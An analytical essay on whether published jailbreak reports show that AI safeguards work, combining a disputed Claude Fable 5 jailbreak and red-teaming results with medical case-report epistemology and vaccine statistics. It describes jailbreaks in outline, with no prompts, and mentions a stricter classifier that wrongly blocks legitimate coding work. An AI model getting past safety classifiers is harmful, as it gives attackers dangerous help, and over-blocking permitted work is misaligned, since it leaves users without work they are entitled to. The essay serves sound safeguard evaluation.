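# Case reports as evidence for whether an AI safeguard works

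## Case reports, safeguards and what it means for a safeguard to work

A case report describes one event, or a few, without a control group or a count of the events nobody reported. The term comes from medicine, where doctors have long published descriptions of individual patients. Public evidence about AI safeguards, the measures meant to stop an AI system from causing or assisting harm, often takes the same form. A user posts an exchange in which a chatbot gave forbidden help, or a company describes an attack it blocked. Events after release matter more because testing before release has limits. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, noted that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also found that reliable testing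 had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a language model whose safeguards divert requests on sensitive subjects, such as cyberattacks and biology, to a weaker model. Shortly afterwards a user who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past them. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the user posted screenshots as proof and said the model had given useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. A reader might conclude from this that the safeguards do not work. The security expert Bruce Schneier comes close to that conclusion in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on Schneier on Security, where he wrote that the restriction "was bypassed within days".

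Anthropic disagreed on nearly every point. The company told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available in public sources. It added that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence of anyone getting genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards. An outsider with only the screenshots cannot settle this. Part of the dispute is about facts, such as which model wrote the text, but a good part is about what counts as a jailbreak and what it would mean for the safeguard to have worked.

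### The basic terms

Safeguards come in different kinds. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it identifies as dangerous. Other safeguards act on the user. For example, OpenAI suspended the accounts of people who had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Developers also restrict access, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. Because developers combine these measures, a report that a safeguard failed needs to specify which one. According to Anthropic, Pliny had talked the model out of its refusals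 but had not bypassed the classifiers, which are the company's main defence.

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. The screenshots, if authentic, may well show one by that definition. Anthropic's spokesperson used a narrower definition, under which a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and also give meaningful assistance with a high-risk activity. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and put those reported for Fable 5 so far in a "minor" category. Presumably that includes Pliny's, in which case Anthropic did not count it as a jailbreak in early June but counted it as a minor one by the end of the month. The wider definition is more useful for weighing reports because it leaves severity open.

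In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail. In May 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, red-teamed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They got detailed plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid in less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).

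A safeguard's efficacy is how much it changes an outcome from what would have happened without it. A filter on a model too weak to give dangerous help has no efficacy, even though no dangerous help ever gets through. Judging efficacy therefore requires a comparator, a baseline such as the same attack on the same model with the safeguard off.

A second report about Fable 5 shows that the choice of comparator can change the answer. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for all users until 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much less capable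 Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

The comparison there is with another tool the attacker could have used instead, which is a sensible way to test whether the bypass gave anyone a new capability. It provides little evidence of how well Fable 5's classifiers work. Testing that would require running the Amazon attack on Fable 5 itself with the classifiers off. Anthropic was also testing its own product with a great deal at stake, although it reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the safeguards too and judged them extraordinarily strong.

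### Four claims behind "it works"

Someone who says that a safeguard works may be asserting any of four things:

1. Zero failures: the safeguard never fails.
2. No universal jailbreak: no single attack opens every forbidden topic.
3. Lower failure rate: the system fails less often than it would with no safeguard.
4. Higher cost: an attacker needs more time or money than before.

Hardly any developer claims that its safeguards never fail. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make a model fully robust to jailbreaks, and compares the situation to ordinary software, which always has vulnerabilities. Yet headline writers tend to hold safeguards to a standard of zero failures when they report a jailbreak. Schneier's post says the guardrails are there to ensure that Fable 5 "can't be used to create cyberattacks", and if that is their purpose, a single bypass is enough to count as failure.

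*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic's safeguards team, defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and draws out highly detailed harmful information. So "every forbidden topic" means nearly every question within one field, such as chemical weapons. The team worries more about these attacks than others because a person without training has many steps to get through and cannot check the answers for errors. An attack that works on only one question in fifty would not help such a person much.

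Researchers choose how much counts as "nearly every". Sharma and colleagues gave their red teamers ten questions, and nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unrestricted model's, the best attempt managed six. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75 percent of the attacker's goals in at least one of five domains. An attack that got answers to eight questions in ten would meet FAR.AI's threshold but not the ten out of ten that Sharma and colleagues required. A report of "a universal jailbreak" is therefore hard to use without knowing the threshold.

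Efficacy means a lower failure rate, so a claim of efficacy needs a comparison. In an automated test with jailbreak attempts that the classifiers had not met in training, Sharma and colleagues found that the guarded system refused over 95 percent, against 14 percent without classifiers. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7 percent. Those figures belong with the result because a filter that blocked everything would score perfectly on the attacks. Even after a large reduction, there can still be enough failures to produce a steady supply of embarrassing screenshots. A system that fails to refuse 5 percent of attempts will fail to refuse 500 out of 10,000.

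Cost is the hardest of the four to judge from a single case report, but it can be estimated. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and calculated what an attacker would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak. The average was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound for those two. They put the difference in cost between models at more than a hundredfold.

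The comparison is between models that differ in much besides their safeguards, so it does not isolate what any one safeguard adds. The effort needed to find a jailbreak also depends heavily on who is attacking. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in 1,000 tries, but when experts chose the combinations, 385 out of 500 were universal.

A reader commenting on Schneier's post argues that the vast majority of users could not do what Pliny did, because Pliny has considerable experience and knows many tricks. That may be true of discovering a technique, but one that took an expert days to find can take a stranger minutes to copy once it is public. Anthropic's proposed severity score for jailbreaks has separate criteria for the effort of turning a jailbreak into an attack and for how easily someone could obtain the technique.

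### How much one observation counts

A report can support one of these claims strongly, weakly or not at all, and the likelihood ratio puts a number on the difference. It states how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if hypothesis A is true) ÷ P(observation, if hypothesis B is true)

A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way. The updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio.

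Suppose an auditor does not know whether a system's classifiers are on (hypothesis A) or off (hypothesis B) and gives the two even odds. The auditor picks one attack at random from the test set of Sharma and colleagues, and the system refuses it. Taking their "over 95 percent" as 95, the refusal has a probability of 0.95 with the classifiers on and 0.14 with them off. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.14, or about 6.8, and the auditor should now be about 87 percent confident that the classifiers are on. Had the system gone along with the attack, the ratio would have been 0.05 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.06. That is 17 to 1 in favour of the classifiers being off, and confidence that they are on would drop to about 5 percent. (The paper gives the two refusal rates; the rest is arithmetic.)

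So one observation can be strong evidence, but its strength depends on the rival hypothesis. If hypothesis B is instead a slightly worse classifier that refuses 90 percent of attacks, the same refusal gives a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which is very weak evidence. The ratio also depends on how the observation arose. These figures assume an attack drawn at random, and the ratio is different for an attack that became public because it succeeded.

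The Fable 5 screenshots are an example. If Anthropic is right that the authentic ones contained only general information, and if its classifiers allow general information by design, then such screenshots are about as likely with working classifiers as with broken ones, and their likelihood ratio would be near 1. Screenshots of detailed instructions for a weapon would be stronger evidence that the classifiers had failed.

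### Where medicine ranks a case report

Medicine weighs evidence more coarsely, by ranking study designs. *Grading evidence and recommendations for public health interventions* (Weightman, Ellis and colleagues, 2005) puts randomised controlled trials and systematic reviews of them at level 1, comparisons without randomisation at level 2, case reports and case series at level 3, and expert opinion at level 4. The *Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care levels of evidence* (2001) instead put descriptive studies in the bottom class with expert opinion, but allow "dramatic results from uncontrolled studies" to rank higher.

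Randomised trials rank above case reports because they compare patients who got a treatment with a similar group who did not. A case report may describe a patient who took a drug and recovered, but the patient might have recovered anyway. A trial adds a group that did not get the drug, but people who seek out a treatment may be younger or less ill than people who do not, in which case the groups' outcomes would differ even if the drug were useless. Randomised trials assign the treatment by chance, which tends to even out such differences, including those nobody thought to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Medicine* adds that a trial's protocol fixes in advance how to measure the outcome, which leaves less room for error in measuring it. Case reports have none of these protections. *The clinical case report* (2014), a review of the genre, lists the inability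 to establish cause and effect among the limitations of case reports, but credits them with detecting novelties and generating hypotheses.

The ranking is a default and has its critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a study's reliability depends on whether its biases have been removed, not on which method removed them. The scale of Weightman and colleagues also grades answers to only one question, "did it work?", in the sense of efficacy. That question corresponds to one of the four claims about safeguards, the claim of a lower failure rate. A low rank on it does not settle what a case report can show about the other three.

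None of these medical sources discusses AI, so placing a published jailbreak at level 3 is an analogy. Medicine needs groups and randomisation because a doctor cannot both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. The analogy fails here, because a tester can run the same attack on the same model with the safeguard on and then off, holding everything else fixed, and repeat it as often as the budget allows. This replay test supplies the comparator that a case report lacks. It requires the ability to turn the safeguard off, which for Fable 5 is limited to Anthropic and whoever Anthropic gives access.

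## Discovery and justification: two uses of a report

Most readers of a published jailbreak have to judge it without a replay test. The usual advice is to treat an untested observation as a source of hypotheses and to test those by other means. That advice rests on a distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone finds or proposes a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which people test it and accept or reject it.

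The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced both terms in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He assigned the study of how a thinker arrives at a result to psychology, and the study of how the thinker can defend it to the theory of knowledge. Karl Popper had made much the same distinction in the German original of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), where he held that there is a logic of testing ideas but not of having them. The standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that he got the ring structure of benzene from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The dream is not evidence for or against the ring structure, which chemists accept for other reasons.

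The neurologist Steven Novella applies the distinction to anecdotes in NeuroLogica Blog's *The Context of Anecdotes and Anomalies* (2010). He grants that many medical discoveries began as anecdotes, but he considers anecdotes useless and misleading as tests because people can pick them to support almost any position. On this view, a published jailbreak is a reason to run an experiment but should not count toward its result.

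### Objections to a sharp line

Later philosophers doubted that the two contexts separate so cleanly. Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a discovery usually takes time because scientists have to both notice something and work out what it is. Chemists had collected oxygen before anyone understood that it was a distinct gas, and reaching that understanding took a good deal of testing and argument. Norwood Russell Hanson objected in the 1950s that a scientist can have good reasons for thinking a hypothesis plausible enough to test, and that others can criticize those reasons logically even though they fall short of reasons for believing it.

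Popper's own account of observation also makes the distinction between discovery and justification less sharp. *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series* (Vandenbroucke, 2001) summarises his view that a chance observation strikes people when they did not expect it, so it refutes something they believed and pushes them towards a new conjecture. One event can therefore count against one hypothesis and suggest another. For example, a confirmed jailbreak counts against the claim that the safeguard never fails, and it may also suggest a new hypothesis about why this attack got through.

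Larry Laudan added a stage between the two contexts, which he called the context of pursuit. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he pointed out that scientists often work on theories they do not accept, and that this can be rational. A young theory that is solving problems quickly may deserve effort even if an older rival has solved more of them. The standard for pursuing a hypothesis is lower than the standard for accepting it, but a hypothesis can still fail to meet the lower standard.

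An episode from Vandenbroucke's own research went through all three stages. He and his colleagues were studying a series of people who had died of blood clots in the lungs with no known cause, and they noticed unexpectedly many psychiatric patients among them. The observation did not show why, but it led them to older literature linking antipsychotic drugs to clots, which made the idea worth pursuing. They already had data from an earlier study with a control group, and those data confirmed the association.

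Whether to pursue a hypothesis depends on more than how probable it is. Checking the old data cost Vandenbroucke's group little. By the same reasoning, a doubtful report that a jailbreak yields weapon instructions may deserve a test before a well-documented report that one yields rude jokes. (Laudan wrote about scientific theories, so the extension to jailbreak reports is an analogy.)

### The argument that case reports yield only hypotheses

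Novella's position becomes easier to examine as an argument with premises:

1. Efficacy is comparative, so establishing it takes a comparator.
2. A case report describes what happened and has no comparator.
3. Therefore a case report cannot establish efficacy.

The same premises are also a reason not to dismiss a safeguard hastily. If a report of a blocked attack is not enough to establish that a classifier works, a report of a successful attack cannot establish that it has no effect.

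The conclusion follows only if the report itself must contain the comparison, and Vandenbroucke suggests that it need not. He writes that a case series presumably has a "mental" control group, which is the course the disease would normally have taken or how rarely two things normally occur together. Doctors carry this knowledge in their heads or find it in the literature, and a formal study often consists of making the control group explicit. If he is right, the premise that a case report has no comparator is too strong, because a report has one whenever the reader knows well enough what would have happened otherwise.

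Doctors can be much surer in some cases than in others that a drug caused a patient's symptoms. *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982) reviews side effects first reported in 1963 and includes examples of both. One report described five patients who developed Fanconi syndrome, a rare kidney disorder, after taking degraded tetracycline. Few people take degraded tetracycline and few get Fanconi syndrome, so Venning judged that five patients with both left no reasonable room for doubt. Another report described three women who lost hair while on the contraceptive pill. Similar reports appeared over the following years, but Venning did not accept these as verification. Hair loss and pill use are both common, so many women will have both by coincidence.

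A suspicion can be true even if the mental control group behind it is weak. Another 1963 report linked the pill to heart attacks, which also happen without it. The link was real, but it was first verified seven years later and generally accepted only after controlled studies thirteen years after the original report.

The mental control group can also be wrong. In 1888 Paul Ehrlich published the first case of aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow to make enough blood cells. The patient was a young pregnant woman, and medical authors listed pregnancy as a possible cause from then on. Vandenbroucke reports that when researchers made the comparison explicit, they found far fewer such cases than expected given how many women had been pregnant since 1888. In several of these cases, the anaemia neither improved when the pregnancy ended nor came back with the next one. These findings, together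 with a new series of patients, led the researchers to question the association.

Vandenbroucke takes a "rule of four" from research on occupational disease, which gives a rough idea of when a doctor's mental comparison is good enough for the doctor to notice something. Under this rule, doctors discover a workplace hazard spontaneously only if one physician or agency sees at least four cases within a fairly short time and the exposure makes the disease at least four times as common.

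The likelihood ratio measures how strongly such a cluster supports a hazard over chance. Suppose a clinic averages one case of a disease a year, and the cases are independent. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, it would see four or more cases in about 2 percent of years by chance. If an exposure quadrupled the risk, it would see four or more in about 57 percent of years. The likelihood ratio is about 30, which is strong evidence from a handful of patients and no formal control group. But among a thousand clinics with no hazard, about nineteen would see such a cluster in any given year. Vandenbroucke acknowledges that a cluster may partly be a "random high" and warns that doctors will miss smaller increases in risk, especially for common diseases, unless someone monitors for them.

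The idea of a mental control group helps less with safeguards, which neither he nor Venning discusses, than it does in medicine. To credit a classifier with stopping an attack, a reader needs to know that the model would have helped the attacker if the classifier had been off. Doctors know the usual course of pneumonia from long experience. Nobody has comparable experience with a language model released last week, and models differ in what they can do and in what they refuse without a classifier. When the first jailbreak reports about Claude Fable 5 appeared, only Anthropic and the few partners with access to its less guarded twin, Mythos 5, had much basis for predicting what the model would do without its classifiers.

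An estimate of what a model would do without its safeguard is more reliable when someone else has already measured it in an experiment. Sharma and colleagues found that the model they tested refused few of their jailbreak attempts without classifiers, so a reader who learns that the guarded model refused one of those attempts can reasonably infer that the classifiers made the difference. For an attack outside their test set, the measured refusal rate gives only a guess at how the unguarded model would respond.

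A case report can also contain its own comparison. In a rechallenge, the doctor gives the patient the drug again to see whether the reaction returns. Venning considers this the most satisfactory basis for establishing cause. Five of the 1963 reports used it, including one of short-sightedness after tetracycline. The test compares the same patient on and off the drug. A jailbreak report with a replay test would have the same structure, so the premise that case reports lack a comparator would not apply to it. Doctors also accept some treatments because the effect is so dramatic that the course expected without treatment is not in doubt.

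The "hypotheses only" argument is therefore sound when a report merely describes an outcome that could have many causes, as most blocked attacks could. It fails when the reader has solid knowledge of what would have happened without the safeguard, or when the reporter compared outcomes with and without it.

### How often the suspicions turn out to be right

Novella says that most anecdotal observations turn out to be wrong or misleading, but doesn't give a count. Vandenbroucke defends case reports partly on their record. He describes them as highly sensitive to novelty, meaning that they pick up a large share of new findings. He concedes that they may be less specific as a basis for medical decisions, meaning that they also raise false alarms. In his view, evidence rankings that put randomised trials first work admirably for the final evaluation of treatments, but finding something to evaluate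 is a different task. Sildenafil (Viagra), for example, came from someone noticing a side effect of a medicine for high blood pressure.

He relies on Venning's finding that 35 of 47 anecdotal reports of side effects were "clearly correct" after further investigation, and calls this record of accuracy "amazingly good". The figure is accurate, but Venning's method makes it less impressive as a record of prediction.

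Venning searched the 1963 issues of four leading medical journals and found 52 first reports of suspected reactions. Five were deliberate studies, which left 47 anecdotes. He first judged whether each was convincing on its own evidence, and 28 were. In half of those, the cause was hardly in doubt, for instance because the patient collapsed immediately or reacted at the site of an injection. The other half had rechallenge data, a known pharmacological explanation or, in the tetracycline case, a repeated rare event. He looked for verification over the following 18 years only for the remaining 19, and found it for 7.

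| Venning's 47 anecdotal reports | Number | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing when published | 28 | 28, on the evidence in the report |
| In need of verification | 19 | 7, on later evidence |
| All | 47 | 35 |

So four fifths of the successes were reports that a careful reader could have accepted in 1963. Later evidence confirmed 37 percent of the reports that were in real doubt. Venning wanted drug regulators to sort anecdotes by explicit criteria, and warned that, at worst, about two thirds of the doubtful ones were false alarms. The true share could be lower, because an unverified reaction may still be real. Eight of the twelve unverified suspicions concerned rare conditions, which might not have recurred often enough for anyone to report them.

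A later survey was much less favorable to case reports. In *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (2006), Loke, Price and colleagues took 63 suspected reactions that five medical journals had published in 1997 and searched for follow-up studies as of 2003. They found no further detailed evaluation of 52 of them (83 percent). Controlled studies supported the suspicion in three cases. The researchers concluded that published case reports are of limited value because people seldom try to confirm them.

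The figures 3 out of 63 and 35 out of 47 are not comparable estimates of accuracy, because Venning accepted strong evidence inside a report, while Loke and colleagues counted only evidence that came afterwards. Most of their 63 suspicions were neither confirmed nor refuted, because nobody had investigated them. Their survey mainly measures how rarely medicine gets from pursuing a suspicion to justifying it.

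In *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed to do*, a reply to the survey, the pharmacologist Russmann (2006) objected that Loke and colleagues had judged case reports by the wrong task. For him, the main question is whether most important side effects first come to light through case reports, and at what cost. He considers the reports an efficient and nearly free source of signals, and he agreed with Loke and colleagues that more of those signals should be formally studied. If a hypothesis goes untested for six years, the fault does seem to lie with whoever could have tested it. But his reply does not help a doctor who has only the report to go on, so the survey's warning still applies to that doctor.

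Collecting more reports has not solved the problem. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) examined 56 suspected new reactions to 24 drugs, which researchers had found by statistical analysis of large reporting databases. The analysis compares how often a reaction appears in reports for one drug with how often it appears in reports for others. A search for follow-up work found no study that confirmed any of the 56. The databases do not record how many people took each drug, so they cannot be used to calculate how often a reaction occurs. The analysis is also quick enough that someone can run hundreds of comparisons and publish the ones that stand out.

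A public database of AI incidents would have the same gap if it recorded failures without the number of attempts. These studies include no survey of jailbreak reports comparable to Venning's, and his percentages should not be applied to such reports. His sorting step can still be used. A reviewer can first check what evidence each report contains, such as complete logs or a replay test, and group the reports that lack it separately. Averaging the two groups together would make the weak reports look better than they are.

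### How cases support a causal claim

This report has so far treated a case as a single data point, which is weak evidence compared with a trial. Morgan (2012), in *Case Studies*, questions that treatment. She observes that critics usually compare case studies with statistics and laboratory experiments as ways of justifying claims. Even for justification, she sees a defence of case studies, which she calls "infirming". A case study draws on many different pieces of evidence, any of which could independently undermine its account. An account that survives all of them has passed several tests, although it concerns only one case.

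The Fable 5 screenshots were open to checks of this kind, since any one of Anthropic's objections could discredit the story on its own. A report with full logs gives critics more to challenge, which makes it more valuable if it holds up. But passing such checks mostly supports the account of what happened. It does not show what the model would have done with the safeguard off, so the problem of the comparator remains.

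Morgan thinks case studies may be more powerful in discovery than in justification. In discovery, the researcher has to fit all the pieces of the case into one explanation, whereas in justification a critic can use them one at a time. A statistical test on thousands of jailbreak attempts can give a failure rate without explaining why the failures occurred. Someone who works through one failure in detail has to explain why the classifier labeled that particular request, with its particular wording, as harmless.

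In *The Overlooked Role of Cases in Causal Attribution in Medicine*, Ankeny (2014) describes how such explanations become causal claims. She starts from an apparent weakness in case reports, that they describe particular patients without filtering out details irrelevant to the explanation. In her account, practitioners get around this by bringing cases together, and they regard something as a cause if changing it would be a way of changing the outcome. They arrive at causal attributions and predictions that others can test.

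Several of the reports Ankeny cites concern caffeine. In one, a young man's heart stopped after he drank too many energy drinks. In another, a patient developed an irregular heartbeat after taking a health-food product. In a third, a woman with anorexia had a heart attack after an overdose of caffeine. The patients differed in age, health and the product they took, but all three had a large dose of caffeine. That dose is the natural candidate for the cause, since it is also something a doctor can change. If it is the cause, people at risk who avoid large doses should have fewer such episodes, which a formal study could test. Drawing on Ankeny's work, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that cases can help doctors identify a cause they can manipulate, and so treat a patient, even when no stronger evidence exists.

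Details that seem irrelevant today may matter once someone compares several cases. This is a reason to record the model version, the settings and the whole exchange in a jailbreak report, including failed attempts, even if the reporter is confident about which part made the jailbreak succeed.

Anthropic's response to the Amazon report resembles the manipulation step. The company said the requests fell into a borderline area of the classifier's coverage, and it retrained the classifier to recognise the behaviour in the report. By its own figures, relayed in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, the new version blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. If the old version usually let the technique through, this result is good evidence that the gap in coverage was the cause and that retraining closed it. To measure the difference exactly, we would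 need the old version's blocking rate on the same attempts. The result concerns only one technique, so it provides little evidence about how the new classifier handles attacks that nobody has reported yet.

### Acting on a report before believing it

Accepting a hypothesis and acting on it are different decisions. A doctor may stop a drug on the suspicion that it is damaging a patient's liver, while thinking it more likely that something else is to blame. Decision theory has a simple rule for such cases. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is true, B the harm that action prevents if it is true, and C the cost of acting if it is false. Acting is better than waiting when

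p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (B + C)

Of Venning's 19 doubtful reports, 7 proved right. If we use that share as p, acting on such a report makes sense when the harm prevented would be more than about 1.7 times the harm caused by a false alarm. A serious reaction to a drug with good substitutes would easily meet that condition. Venning wrote that a false-alarm rate of two thirds "cannot represent a logical basis for any regulatory action". That seems too strong. It may be right about taking a valuable drug off the market, but a false alarm does much less harm if it leads only to a warning to doctors or an order for a study.

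Regulators and drug companies have often acted on case reports. According to Vandenbroucke, case reports prompted most if not all of a series of drug withdrawals in the years before he wrote, from weight-loss drugs to anti-inflammatory painkillers. Rawlins notes in *Case reports* that published case reports also gave the first warnings that thalidomide caused birth defects and that the heart drug practolol damaged the eyes and skin. Editors of drug reference books also act on unconfirmed reports. Loke and colleagues found that one British reference work had added 15 of the suspected reactions to its entries and another had added 7, although only one of the additions in each book had been confirmed. The difference suggests that the editors had no common threshold, and Loke and colleagues criticised the lack of a system.

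Acting early on a suspicion can make it impossible to find out whether it was right. The antidepressant phenoxypropazine left the market because of liver damage after a first report of two patients, and nobody could then verify the reaction. Venning found that report convincing because five chemically related drugs had already been associated with the same harm. His 35 correct reports therefore include at least one that could not be confirmed.

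The US government also acted on a report, the one from Amazon's researchers, when it issued its 12 June order against Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and the government's letter did not specify the national security concern. Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a jailbreak. Officials had so far described the jailbreak only verbally, according to The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

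Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes Anthropic's objection that "a narrow potential jailbreak" should not be cause for recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people use. The company argued that applying such a standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. In terms of the decision rule, this is mostly an argument about B and C, since there was little doubt that some kind of bypass existed. Anthropic held that the bypass exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which makes B small, and that a recall on this scale makes C very large.

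The argument is reasonable, and the later comparison with weaker models supports it on the size of the harm. But Anthropic is the source of that comparison and of most of what the public knows about the government's reasons. Officials deciding on 12 June had to consider that the bypass might have opened up the capabilities Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners. If they thought that even modestly likely, a temporary suspension could be defensible even if no one had established that the safeguards did not work. An indefinite suspension would be much harder to defend on the same evidence.

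Unlike the withdrawal of phenoxypropazine, the suspension left the means of testing in place. Anthropic still had the model and both versions of the classifier, and government researchers could examine them while the public had no access. Some of the harm has continued since the suspension ended, because the stricter classifier wrongly blocks more legitimate programming and debugging work, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026).

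Anthropic has since begun drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for judging how severe a jailbreak is and how developers should respond, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Such a framework could settle the criteria for judging jailbreak reports before the next alarm, as Venning wanted for anecdotes about drugs. However, developers would be setting the threshold for action against their own products, and they bear much of the harm from a false alarm but only part of the harm from a serious jailbreak that is missed.

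## What one confirmed failure refutes

A confirmed jailbreak report shows that someone got past an active safeguard and the model gave dangerous help. What that failure refutes depends on whether the developer had claimed that the safeguard never fails, that it has no universal jailbreak, that it lowers the failure rate, or that it makes attacks harder.

### Zero failures and no universal jailbreak

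One confirmed failure refutes the claim that a safeguard never fails, however many attacks the safeguard has blocked. If the claim were true, the probability of a failure would be zero, so the likelihood ratio is zero, and multiplying any prior odds by it gives zero. Blocked attacks cannot prove the claim, because even after ten thousand of them the next attack could succeed. Popper built his philosophy of science on this asymmetry between refutation and proof.

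In practice people see a report of a failure, and reports can be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor is 90 percent confident that a safeguard never fails, and then a convincing report of a failure appears. The auditor thinks such a report had a 50 percent chance of appearing if the safeguard sometimes fails, and a 2 percent chance of appearing through fraud or error if it never does. The likelihood ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.50, or 0.04, so the auditor's confidence should drop to about 26 percent. It should drop to zero only if the failure is confirmed, which requires ruling out fraud and error.

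A confirmed failure matters most when a plan depends on the safeguard never failing. If a company justifies releasing a model with dangerous knowledge by claiming that its classifier catches every request for that knowledge, one confirmed miss removes the justification, however rare misses are.

A single attack can also refute the claim that no universal jailbreak exists, but a single answer is not enough. The report must show that the same attack got answers to enough questions in a field to pass the developer's threshold, and it must give the number of tries. Suppose each try has a 5 percent chance of working, whatever the question. An attacker who makes up to 100 tries on each of ten questions has about a 94 percent chance of getting all ten answers. That result is worth reporting, but the attack is hardly the reliable method that Sharma and colleagues had in mind when they defined a universal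 jailbreak.

### Why the failure rate stays open

The same problem arises with vaccines. Even a highly effective vaccine will have some "breakthrough" cases, in which vaccinated people fall ill, and these may weaken public confidence in the vaccine (Flannery, Andrews and colleagues, 2023, *Estimation of vaccine effectiveness using the screening method*).

Suppose 1,000 people would all catch a disease if there were no vaccine. If 90 percent of them are vaccinated and the vaccine prevents 90 percent of infections, 90 of the 900 vaccinated people fall ill, as do all 100 unvaccinated people. Vaccinated people therefore account for 90 of the 190 cases, or about 47 percent.

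Someone who looked only at the patients might conclude that the vaccine does next to nothing, since almost half of them had had it. Yet a vaccinated person's risk is a tenth of an unvaccinated person's. If the vaccine were useless, vaccinated people would make up 90 percent of the cases, because they make up 90 percent of the population. In general, with coverage c and efficacy e,

share of cases in vaccinated people = c × (1 − e) ÷ (1 − c × e)

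which here is 0.09 ÷ 0.19. With efficacy fixed at 90 percent, the share depends heavily on coverage:

| Coverage | Cases per 1,000 people | Share of cases in vaccinated people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 550 | 9% |
| 80% | 280 | 29% |
| 90% | 190 | 47% |
| 99% | 109 | 91% |
| 100% | 100 | 100% |

As coverage rises, breakthrough cases make up more and more of a shrinking total.

Real outbreaks follow the same pattern. Of 312 children who caught mumps in England in 2004 and early 2005 and were old enough for two doses of vaccine, 149 (48 percent) had had at least one dose. Yet Cohen, White and colleagues (2007), in *Vaccine Effectiveness Estimates, 2004–2005 Mumps Outbreak, England*, estimated that one dose was about 88 percent effective and two doses about 95 percent. (Epidemiologists usually say "effectiveness" when they measure efficacy outside a trial.) *Increase in invasive disease caused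 by Haemophilus influenzae b, the Netherlands* reports that people who had received the required doses in time made up 55 percent of the cases in the eligible population between 2015 and 2019.

Epidemiologists can also run the calculation backwards. In the screening method, which Orenstein and colleagues proposed in 1985 for measles outbreaks, they compare the vaccinated share of cases, s, with coverage:

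e = 1 − [s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [c ÷ (1 − c)]

If s is lower than c, the vaccine probably has some effect. Flannery and colleagues describe how an unexpectedly high share of breakthrough cases was a sign that COVID-19 vaccines were less effective against the Delta variant. But the method needs an accurate coverage figure. If 47 percent of cases are in vaccinated people, estimated efficacy is 90 percent at 90 percent coverage, but 84 percent at 85 percent coverage. Cohen and colleagues recalculated their estimates assuming that true coverage was up to 5 percent higher than reported.

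These researchers write only about vaccines, so applying their reasoning to AI is an analogy. When a developer puts a classifier on all traffic to a chatbot, coverage is 100 percent, and every jailbreak is a breakthrough case, whether the classifier stops half of all attacks or 99.9 percent. A headline that a model was jailbroken "despite its safeguards" therefore doesn't help readers distinguish the weaker classifier from the stronger one. The number of failures would differ greatly between them, but one report gives neither that number nor the number of attempts.

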